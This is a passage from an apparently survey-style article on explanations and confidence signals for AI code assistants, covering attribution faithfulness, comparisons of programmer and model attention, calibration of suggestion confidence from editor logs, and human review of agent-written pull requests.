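The question about faithfulness in that survey measured plausibility, because participants could compare the highlighting with their own idea of what mattered but couldn't see what had influenced GPT-4.1-nano. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment rests on people's perceptions and that they can't claim the results match the model's internal decision process.

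The difference matters most when the model has made a mistake. Suppose the model wrote `>` in the pass-mark function because it had seen many similar comparisons with `>`, and the words "at least" had no influence. Two tools shade the request and surrounding code differently.

| What the tool shades | Likely reaction | Correct about the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The words "at least" | Makes sense | No |
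| The variable name `pass_mark`, but not "at least" | Looks wrong | Yes |

The first display would probably get a higher rating. It suggests that the model took the requirement into account, so the developer has less reason to check the operator. The second looks odd, but it could lead the developer to wonder why "at least" had no effect and find the error. A company that chose between the tools by their ratings would therefore probably choose the one that makes the error harder to notice.

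Low ratings are just as ambiguous. When participants disagreed with CodeQ's rationales, the rationales may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately described a model that reasons badly. The participants may also have been wrong about how language models work, like the IBM engineers who thought a translation model followed fixed rules.

Researchers therefore have to check faithfulness against the model itself. The methods in these studies do this to different degrees:

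- A counterfactual from Cito and colleagues is correct in a narrow sense, because the classifier really does change its verdict. But when there are 124 of them, the five that a developer sees may give a one-sided picture.
- A CodeQ rationale is enough to produce the same token, but only in the retrained model.
- FeatureSHAP measures real changes in the output, although its similarity score can make a decisive phrase look unimportant.
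- AsC-Viz and ASTrust report the model's probabilities and do not identify which parts of the input caused them.

Ratings are more trustworthy as evidence of readability, since people know whether they can follow a diagram. If only about half of participants find CodeQ's diagrams easy to read, the diagrams need work even if they are faithful. Comments can also show designers how people misread a display.

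Researchers could test whether ratings also identify the explanations that help by using errors whose cause they know. For example, they could add a misleading comment to a file, confirm that the model makes the error only when the comment is there, and ask developers to find the cause. Some developers would see an attribution that points to the comment, some would see one that points to a more obvious but irrelevant part of the request, and others would see none. If developers rated the irrelevant attribution as highly as the correct one but found the cause less often with it, high ratings would be poor evidence that an attribution helps.

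## Comparisons of what programmers and models attend to

Khati and colleagues compared CodeQ's rationales with the tokens that participants had marked themselves, and found that the two hardly overlapped for Python. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison the focus of their studies. They record which parts of the code or the request programmers concentrate on, compute an attribution for a model doing the same task, and measure how well the two agree. Many of them hope that a model which attends to the same things as people will be easier to explain and trust. They usually call both sides "attention", although the model's side may be attention weights, SHAP scores or some other attribution.

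### Recording programmers' attention

An eye tracker records fixations, the short moments when a person's eyes rest on one spot. Programmers can read code in a normal editor while the tracker runs, but it can't reliably identify the single symbol they are looking at. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) therefore credited each fixation to the four characters on either side and to the lines directly above and below. If someone looked at the `>` in the pass-mark function, parts of the neighbouring lines would get the same credit. A long look can also have several causes. *EyeLayer* (2026), which builds gaze data into a model that summarises code, treats fixations as a sign of how much effort it takes to understand the code, but a confusing variable name may take effort without mattering to the task.

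In *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023) tracked programmers' attention without special equipment, using an editor that blurs everything except the token at the cursor and three tokens on either side. To check the method, they asked ten people questions that could only be answered from a known part of the code, typically two lines long. On average, people spent 69 percent of the recorded time on that part. Because people can't glance around the blurred code, they may read differently than they would at work.

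The third method is to ask programmers which words they consider important. For *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two experienced programmers from their own team mark the essential words in 1,138 short task descriptions. The two marked about 7 of every 30 words. They agreed well, though they had discussed the first 20 descriptions and settled on four types of word to look for. Such labels show which words people think are important, and these may not be the words they look at.

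Most of the studies then rank the tokens by each side's attention and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here are invented figures for one line of the pass-mark function:

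| Token | Programmer's share of time | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| `>` | 0.40 (1st) | 0.20 (3rd) |
| `pass_mark` | 0.30 (2nd) | 0.45 (1st) |
| `s` | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.25 (2nd) |
| `if` | 0.10 (4th) | 0.10 (4th) |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. That is a high correlation for this research, but the faulty operator is only third of four in the model's ranking.

Programmers also differ from one another, which limits how closely a model can be expected to agree with them. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (Su and McMillan, 2026) compared each participant with the others in three eye-tracking datasets, using Pearson's correlation on viewing times instead of ranks. The correlation averaged 0.53 and 0.38 in two studies where people described Java code, but only 0.21 in a study where people looked for memory bugs in C. Su and McMillan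 suggest that either the language or the task could explain the difference. If the task does, programmers agree least about where to look when they are searching for bugs, and their gaze is a poor target for a tool meant to help with that search.

### Agreement on code

The studies of exploring, repairing and summarising code came to quite different results.

| | Exploring | Repairing | Summarising |
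|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 developers | 27, mostly developers and academics | 27 programmers |
| Material | 45 questions about code in three languages | 16 faulty Java programs | 68 Java methods |
| Record of people | Eye tracking | Blurred editor | Eye tracking |
| Measure of the model | Attention weights | Attention weights | SHAP |
| Average correlation | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.35 and 0.44 | No consistent relation |

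In the study of exploration, Paltenghi and colleagues gave developers and models the same questions, such as what would happen if a function call were left out. The correlation between the developers' attention and the models' was 0.22 for CodeGen and 0.20 for InCoder, which were trained on code, but 0.04 for GPT-J, which was trained mostly on ordinary text. The three models, all from 2021 or 2022, gave answers that were at least partly right in 36 to 39 percent of cases, compared with almost 70 percent for the developers.

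The researchers also studied the order in which developers moved through the code. Their method, follow-up attention, checks which tokens attend to one piece of code in one layer of the network and which attend to another piece in the next layer. If these are largely the same tokens, it links the two pieces. For each starting point, the researchers compared the three most strongly linked lines with the three lines a developer was most likely to look at next. These overlapped by 47 percent, while two developers' lines overlapped by 42.3 percent. On rank correlation, developers agreed more with each other (0.56) than with the method (0.49). The attention weights therefore contain some information about how people read code, but the researchers compared many ways of extracting it on the same sessions, which tends to inflate the best method's score.

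The repair study by Huber and colleagues found closer agreement between models and developers, with average correlations of 0.44 for Recoder and 0.35 for SequenceR, compared with 0.56 between developers. These averages exclude every pair whose correlation was not statistically significant. In a program of 100 tokens, that removes any correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2, so the averages are probably too high. Paltenghi and colleagues counted every pair, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Huber and colleagues also highlighted the faulty line for the developers, and the models were given its location, which left less room for disagreement.

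Even so, the two models distributed their attention very differently. SequenceR gave 67 percent of its attention to the faulty line and Recoder gave 13 percent, compared with 37 percent for the developers. The developers also paid a lot of attention to operators, which neither model did. Huber and colleagues call this a possible blind spot. But two of the 16 faults were wrong comparison operators, like the one in the pass-mark function, and both models produced correct fixes for them. Either the models didn't need to concentrate on the operator, or they did and the attention weights didn't show it.

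*Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP scores from six set-ups, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, with the number and length of programmers' fixations, and found no consistent correlation. For any pairing of a model with people, the correlation was significant for at most 22 percent of the Java methods. That is more than the 5 percent expected by chance, but the significant correlations were split between positive and negative, with many near 0.5 and many near −0.5, and their averages ranged from −0.33 to 0.01. The models agreed well with each other. They relied more than people on comments, return values and literal values, and less on calls to other methods.

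Li and colleagues offer two main interpretations. SHAP may be a poor way to measure what a model focuses on, or models may really summarise code differently from people. A third possibility is that SHAP values and eye fixations are too different to compare. SHAP measures how much the summary changes when a token is missing, while fixations measure where someone spent time reading. A comment that states a method's purpose could determine the whole summary but take a programmer only a second to read.

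### Agreement on the request

Those studies differ in task, recording method and model, so they can't show how much the attention measure matters by itself. Kou and colleagues come closer to isolating its effect by computing the same models' attention on the same task descriptions in twelve ways. Six used attention weights. Four used gradients, which estimate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. The other two changed the task description. SHAP deleted words, and BERT masking replaced each word with a plausible alternative.

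The researchers compared the five or ten highest-scoring words with the words the programmers had marked. They measured the overlap with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The table gives averages over five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters.

| Measure of the model | Top 5 words | Top 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Gradients (four versions) | 37.5–38.3% | 46.0–47.9% |
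| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% |
| Attention weights (six versions) | 24.4–33.2% | 39.8–47.2% |

BERT masking came closest to picking the words the programmers had marked, and SHAP did badly. About a third of SHAP's top words were ones the programmers had marked, and this share stayed the same whether it picked five, ten or twenty, as it would if the words were picked at random. On the study's other measure, which corrects for chance, SHAP scored slightly above chance.

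The choice of measure can even change which model looks most human:

| Model | Tasks solved | Overlap by BERT masking, top 5 | Overlap by SHAP, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 47.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 30.0% | 31.7% |

Kou and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed least with programmers and suggest that very large models may have developed their own way of reasoning. They base this on agreement measured with BERT masking. When agreement is measured with SHAP, GPT-4 agreed with programmers slightly more than any other model did.

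They recommend trying BERT masking first because it agrees best with human attention. This reason is questionable because a researcher who picks a measure for its resemblance to human attention cannot then use it to test whether the model's attention resembles human attention. The choice also favours plausible attributions over faithful ones.

In a separate part of the study, 22 students rated three displays for each of eight tasks that CodeGen had attempted. The displays highlighted the ten words scored highest by SHAP, gradients or attention weights; the students did not see BERT masking. On a seven-point scale for how well the highlights matched the students' own attention, SHAP averaged 5.13, gradients 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. SHAP also came first for explaining why the model had succeeded or failed and for whether students wanted to see the display in real use, though its lead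 over gradients on the real-use question was small (5.04 against 4.56, p = 0.05). But for the same model and number of words, SHAP had overlapped less with the programmers' marks than gradients had, 41.1 against 49.2 percent. Overlap with two labellers therefore did not predict which method other programmers preferred, at least on these eight tasks. After seeing the displays, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model, and some asked which words had led to which parts of the code.

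### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. Recent studies mostly use programmers' gaze to train models rather than comparing it with the models' attention. *EyeMulator* (2025), for example, trains code models to imitate that gaze and compares attention maps only in an appendix.

The most recent comparison, *CogAdapt* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), used eye movements and brain activity from 37 people reading 32 Java programs. The models were versions of Qwen and GLM that send each token through only a few of their specialised parts. The researchers measured how decisively the model chose among those parts and how much its internal representation changed at each point in the code. These measures correlated positively with the human signals in 75 to 83 percent of the regions they analysed, but that percentage does not show how strong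 the correlations were. The measures also describe where the model does more computation and do not identify which tokens caused its output.

Su and McMillan asked two small commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict the next five or six words a programmer would look at. When programmers were reading code, 4 to 5 percent of the predicted words were right, compared with 22 to 23 percent for a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on gaze data. The researchers suggest that commercial models may attend to different tokens from programmers. But the test shows only that the models are bad at predicting where people look, and a programmer might be equally bad at it and still read code well.

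### Whether agreement makes an explanation more useful

Kou and colleagues argue that people trust models more when the models attend to the same things they do. That may be true, but developers need explanations that help them notice when the model is wrong.

A mismatch between what programmers and models attend to sometimes reveals a mistake. In one error that Kou and colleagues examined, CodeGen was asked to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but its code required at least one "b". The words "followed by zero or more" were not among those the model attended to most, and a developer who saw that might well have found the error. The researchers judged that attention could explain the errors in 57 of 211 faulty programs, or 27 percent. For GPT-4, it could explain only 3 of 39.

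Even these figures overstate how much attributions could help, because in 25 of the 57 cases the model had attended to the right word but interpreted it wrongly. When asked for the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics, CodeGen attended strongly to "bell" but wrote a factorial function. An attribution that highlighted "bell" would match what a programmer considers important and make the code look more trustworthy than it is. In the other 32 programs, or 15 percent, the model seemed to have missed an important word. The researchers didn't check how often this also happened when the code was correct. Given the low overall overlap, it was probably common, and each case would give the developer a false alarm.

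Agreement between programmers and a model about which code matters is not a reliable sign of a good model. CodeParrot matched the programmers' marks about as well as CodeGen but solved far fewer tasks. In Huber and colleagues' study, Recoder fixed five of the 16 bugs and SequenceR fixed six, but they suggest that closer agreement may go with better repairs because Recoder had outperformed SequenceR in earlier tests. Paltenghi and colleagues found more agreement on correct answers than on wrong ones for InCoder, but not for the other two models. Li and colleagues found no relation between agreement and the quality of summaries, but their p-values imply fewer than 50 cases, too few to reliably detect a correlation below about 0.4.

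The clearest evidence comes from outside programming. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) trained models on records of where people looked in images and charts. Pairing each image with the gaze record from a different image removed nearly all the agreement with people, but accuracy stayed practically the same, at 55.8 percent compared with 55.9.

Another, simpler objection is that an attribution in perfect agreement with a developer's attention would highlight only what the developer was already looking at. A developer who has overlooked the words "at least" needs the display to highlight them, but doing so would lower the correlation.

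Agreement between models and programmers makes more sense as a goal for navigation. A developer who is new to a file might benefit from knowing which line others read next, and Paltenghi and colleagues propose using follow-up attention for this. They did not show its suggestions to developers, so we don't know whether the suggestions would help people understand code better or faster. The other studies did not test whether developers work better with such help either. Huber and colleagues told developers where the fault was, and the students who saw attributions in the study by Kou and colleagues only rated them. None of the correlations measures whether a developer found an error.

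## Evidence from code editors in daily use

Most of the studies so far took place in laboratories, workshops or surveys, where people knew they were being studied. Code editors also record what programmers do with suggestions during ordinary work. These logs cover far more people than an experiment can, but they show how developers respond to marks only if the editor displays them.

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's confidence in its code suggestions could have predicted which ones developers would keep. They analysed 24.8 million records from almost 760,000 devices, covering January to June 2025. The suggestions came from Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model made by JetBrains, which employs several of the researchers and sells integrated development environments (IDEs), code editors with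 built-in tools for running and debugging programs. Each suggestion had been shown, without confidence marks, to a developer writing Java, Python or Kotlin, and developers accepted 26 percent of them.

### One score for a whole suggestion

Koohestani and colleagues gave each suggestion a single score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For a suggestion of $k$ tokens, this is

$$\text{conf} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{k} p_t(y_t)\Bigr)^{1/k} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log p_t(y_t)\Bigr).$$

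If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.10, the score is $(0.99^9 \times 0.10)^{1/10} = 0.79$, the same as for ten tokens that each have 0.79. The doubtful token affects the score even less in a longer suggestion. With 64 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the score is 0.96, which gives a developer no reason to look for a problem. The lowest token probability, which Lin and colleagues found more informative than averages for code revisions, would still be 0.10.

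The outcome was how much of the suggestion ended up in the code. If $a$ is the suggestion and $b$ is the code that the developer kept, the preserved ratio is

$$Y = 1 - \frac{L(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $L$ is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn $a$ into $b$, and the bars stand for length. The ratio is 1 if the developer kept everything and 0 if nothing matches. Developers could accept just the first part of a suggestion, but they did so in only 0.059 percent of the records, so the researchers rounded the ratio to 0 or 1. In effect, the outcome is whether the developer accepted the suggestion.

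### Platt scaling, for everyone and for one person

Koohestani and colleagues adjusted the scores with Platt scaling, the S-shaped curve that Gros and Devanbu also used:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,\cdot\,\text{conf}\,+\,\beta)}}$$

Here $w$ is the slope and $\beta$ the offset. With the invented values $w = 4$ and $\beta = -4$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.40 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.12. These values would suit a model whose scores are much higher than the rate at which developers accept its suggestions. If the scores don't help predict acceptance, the best slope is zero, and every suggestion gets the same estimate. An offset of −1.05 would make that estimate 0.26, the average acceptance rate.

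Koohestani and colleagues fitted one general calibrator on about 20,000 examples. For each, they removed a few lines from an existing file, had Mellum fill the gap and compared the result with the original lines. They then tested this calibrator on the logs, along with others that kept learning from one developer's decisions, or only from that developer's decisions on one project. Each of these others started from an existing calibrator, and the researchers scored its predictions on each new batch of decisions before using that batch to update its curve.

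The table gives expected calibration error and the Brier skill score, which compares the predictions with a forecast that uses only the average acceptance rate.

| Calibrator | Calibration error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| One for everyone | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| One per developer | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| One per developer and project | 0.068 | 0.013 |

The general calibrator removed most of the overconfidence, but it was slightly worse at predicting decisions than assuming a 26 percent chance every time. Separate calibrators for the three languages didn't solve this. The Python calibrator raised the skill from −0.018 to −0.005, while the Java and Kotlin calibrators lowered it a little. Koohestani and colleagues conclude in an abstract for the FSE 2026 software engineering conference that general Platt scaling does not consistently make confidence a more useful sign of reliability.

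Some of the scores on the training examples look wrong. The general calibrator had a skill of −0.698 on them, but a fitted curve should rarely do much worse than a constant on its own training data. Perhaps the researchers calculated the baseline on unrounded outcomes. The baseline for the logs is consistent, since a 26 percent acceptance rate gives $0.26 \times 0.74 = 0.192$, the Brier score they report.

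Personal calibrators helped when there was enough data. Their skill averaged 0.009 for the least active developers and 0.024 for the most active. Splitting the data further by project did harm where data was scarce, and skill was −0.040 for the least active pairs of developer and project. Koohestani and colleagues therefore suggest starting without calibration and switching to a personal calibrator once the editor has recorded enough decisions.

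These gains are small. Even the most active developers' average is below the 0.05 that forecasters in other fields regard as desirable. The skill also varied widely between developers, with an average of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.107. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, about four developers in ten would have got better predictions from their own acceptance rate. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from personalisation, because the personal calibrators learned from real decisions, whereas the general one learned from filled gaps. The study did not include a general calibrator trained on the logs.

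### Why kept code is not the same as correct code

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends on convenience as well as quality. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may dismiss correct code after thinking of a better way to write it, or accept faulty code and fix it later. Developers interviewed by Wang and colleagues said they also dismiss suggestions that interrupt them. The 74 percent of suggestions that developers dismissed therefore probably include a lot of correct code.

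The measure also hides small repairs. A developer might accept the line `if s > pass_mark:` and then change `>` to `>=`. The suggestion has 17 characters and the corrected line has 18, so the preserved ratio is $1 - 1/18 = 0.94$. After rounding, the suggestion counts as fully kept, although the comparison operator, its one important part, was wrong.

Faults that no one notices go into the log as successes, so they would mislead a calibrator just as they would an edit model.

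The logs may also understate how useful model confidence is, because completion tools commonly use it to decide which suggestions to show. If JetBrains did this, developers never saw the suggestions with the lowest confidence.

The low skill therefore doesn't prove that confidence is equally bad at predicting correctness. But token probabilities also did poorly in studies that checked correctness directly, such as Rathnasuriya and Yang's. The logs do show that a company can't simply calibrate the average token probability and expect to know which suggestions its users will want.

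### What developers said they would like to see

The second half of the study by Koohestani and colleagues examined how to display reliability. Three interface designers first spent 90 minutes each sketching ideas with the researchers. The designers advised using visual signals that editors already have, keeping the display sparse, adapting it to the user and the importance of the code, and choosing signals that make clear what developers should do next.

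Five professional developers then gave half-hour interviews. They preferred signals inside the editor that covered several lines at once, and they wanted reasons for a suggestion more than a number. All five said users should be able to set the warning threshold.

Using these answers, the researchers drew two designs and showed pictures of them to 153 professional developers. One added a yellow signal to automatic completions that showed a short message when the user pointed at it. The other coloured lines of medium reliability yellow when a developer asked for code inside the editor.

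| | Signal on completions | Coloured lines in requested code |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (median, 1–5) | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on trust (median, 1–5) | 3 | 3 |
| Disruption (median, 1–5) | 2 | 2 |
| Preferred by | 55 | 76 |

Another 17 developers rejected both designs. Koohestani and colleagues call the preference for coloured lines clear, but if developers in general were evenly divided, a gap this large among the 131 who chose a design would still occur by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100.

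They also conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. The evidence for this comes from the five interviews. The vote can't support the conclusion, because both designs used colour, but it does agree with what programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues just after working with highlights.

Neither result shows that an indicator helps. The developers looked at still pictures and imagined using the designs, and they had no faults to find. The middling score for usefulness suggests that they regarded the feature as optional, which is how Koohestani and colleagues interpret it. The two halves of the study also don't match, because the favoured design colours individual lines while the log analysis tested one score per suggestion. If an editor coloured lines using a signal as weak as that score, developers might like the display at first and learn nothing from it.

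Koohestani and colleagues recommend live tests in which some developers see the indicators and others don't. No field study of token marks seems to have been published as of October 2026. Such a study would need to measure something better than acceptance, such as faults that surface after the code is in use. Otherwise, a display might score well just because it makes people accept more code.

### Microsoft's advice to designers

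Without field evidence, designers have to rely on experiments and guidance. Besides the web page that recommends edit highlights as an example, Microsoft has published a longer review, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024). It covers about 50 papers and describes highlights based on generation probability as partially effective.

That verdict combines two conflicting results. In one experiment, people used a language model to research cars, and highlighting low-probability tokens more than doubled their accuracy, especially when the model had made mistakes. In the LeetCode experiment, the same kind of highlight didn't help. Passi and colleagues suggest the effect may depend on the task. One plausible reason is that a fact about a car usually has one correct value, so a low-probability number is more likely to be wrong, while a low-probability variable name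 may just be one of many good names.

The review overstates the benefits of edit highlights by listing better unit test results among them, although that difference was not significant. Its practical advice is sounder. It recommends that designers explain that a model's uncertainty may accompany errors but does not always indicate one. Such an explanation could have helped the IBM engineers who were puzzled by red brackets.

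Microsoft's warning that measures against overreliance can backfire is also based on experiments outside programming. In one experiment the review describes, giving people background information reduced their agreement with wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent, but it also made them more confident in their own judgement, even when they were wrong. Highlighting the relevant parts of the information did not improve accuracy. In other work, people found explanations convincing even when they contained contradictions or invented facts.

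Newer guidance has not settled which highlights to use. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams three goals: help users understand what the system can do, signal when they should check its output, and make checking easier. For the second goal, Microsoft's web page setting out the framework, *Overreliance on AI*, still suggests highlighting low-probability tokens. This doesn't contradict the LeetCode result, because the framework is meant for answers drawn from reliable documents or search results. But a team building a code editor could easily miss that distinction.

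*Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) repeats Microsoft's advice to test such measures with users. A test of code highlighting should include a suggestion whose only error is in unhighlighted code, because some participants in the LeetCode study assumed that unhighlighted code was correct.

### Who can get the token probabilities

Editors have mostly not adopted these ideas. According to Gros and Devanbu, developers currently get only the code. Displays of token confidence exist mainly in research tools such as TokenScope, by Esmaeili and Fard, which requires access to the model's internals.

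A company with its own model, like JetBrains, can record every token's probability, but anyone who builds on another company's model depends on what its programming interface returns. Many interfaces have an option called logprobs, which returns the logarithms of the token probabilities. Information about this option in OpenAI's recent models comes largely from tests that customers have posted on the company's forum, so it is incomplete and may change without notice.

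- A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have not supplied token probabilities since o1-preview, the first of them.
- A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread about missing probabilities, could get them from those models by switching reasoning off. They disappeared again when the user required the answer to follow a fixed data format.
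- In tests up to March 2026, a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got probabilities for up to 20 candidates per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but had trouble with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, and a sample GPT-5 response in its documentation has an empty field where the probabilities would be. OpenAI lets customers turn off reasoning in the GPT-5.6 models, which may make the probabilities available.

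This leaves toolmakers with an awkward choice, because reasoning is most valuable for difficult code, where developers would also most want a warning. Even if a reasoning model did return probabilities for its final code, they might not be useful warnings. If the model has already chosen `>` in its reasoning, it will probably give `>` a very high probability when it writes the function, even if the choice was doubtful. The useful information about uncertainty would be in the reasoning, which the developer may not see.

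Toolmakers can avoid the problem by sampling several versions of the code or asking the model for its confidence, since both methods need only ordinary output. They can also use an uncertainty signal without showing it to developers. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* proposes that an assistant revise or regenerate code when its uncertainty is high, before the developer sees it. A false alarm would then use computing time rather than the developer's attention. However, of the five uncertainty measures the study compared, those that need a single run of the model were only weakly related to correctness. An assistant relying on them would therefore often rewrite good code and show the developer bad code.

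### Reviewing whole patches by agents

Highlighted tokens suit a programmer who reads a suggestion of a few lines before accepting it. Increasingly, though, an AI agent edits several files, runs the tests and submits the result as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The reviewer may not have written the original request and has other things to look at besides a confidence signal.

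*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how scarce that attention can become. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had generous access to AI tools, first mainly Cursor and later Claude Code. By the end of the study period, the company had labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21.

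The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers who approve without comment may still have read the code, but the approval leaves no evidence that they read it carefully.

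The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. With fewer careful reviews, people may also have noticed fewer faults. The company was unusually keen on AI, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

Other research finds that reviewers are under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code took 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. When He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found no difference in the number of rounds, but the AI-authored ones took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging. According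 to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one company, StrongDM, has told its agents that humans must not review the code.

Marks on single tokens would be hard to use at this scale. After the company set its target, half of the AI-authored pull requests changed at least 66 lines, or about 660 tokens if a line has about ten. To catch half of the wrong tokens, the larger probe tested by Gros and Devanbu also had to mark about 16 percent of the right ones. At that rate, a 66-line pull request would have roughly 100 false alarms. A reviewer who comments on three pull requests a month is unlikely to check them all.

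The signals also become harder to interpret. An agent may write a line, rewrite it after a test fails, and later copy it to another file. The copied tokens would probably have high probabilities whether or not the line was right. The agent can also fix faults that its tests expose, so a larger share of the remaining faults will come from misread requirements or untested cases. Generation probability is least likely to reveal these faults.

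A rougher signal of which pull requests or files to read first might be more useful to reviewers. Some developers in *Level Up!* already used AI review to decide where to focus. But those who had adopted AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code, and some worried about relying on it too much. It is also unclear what reviewers would need to see. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that review records and project policies show little about how individual reviewers judge AI-authored changes, including what evidence they require.

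The decline in human review also makes developers' decisions less reliable as training data for confidence signals. Training on merged code assumes that someone found the code acceptable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no human had reviewed about a third of the pull requests by the end, and humans had approved about half without comment. Training on that code would label any faults in it as correct.
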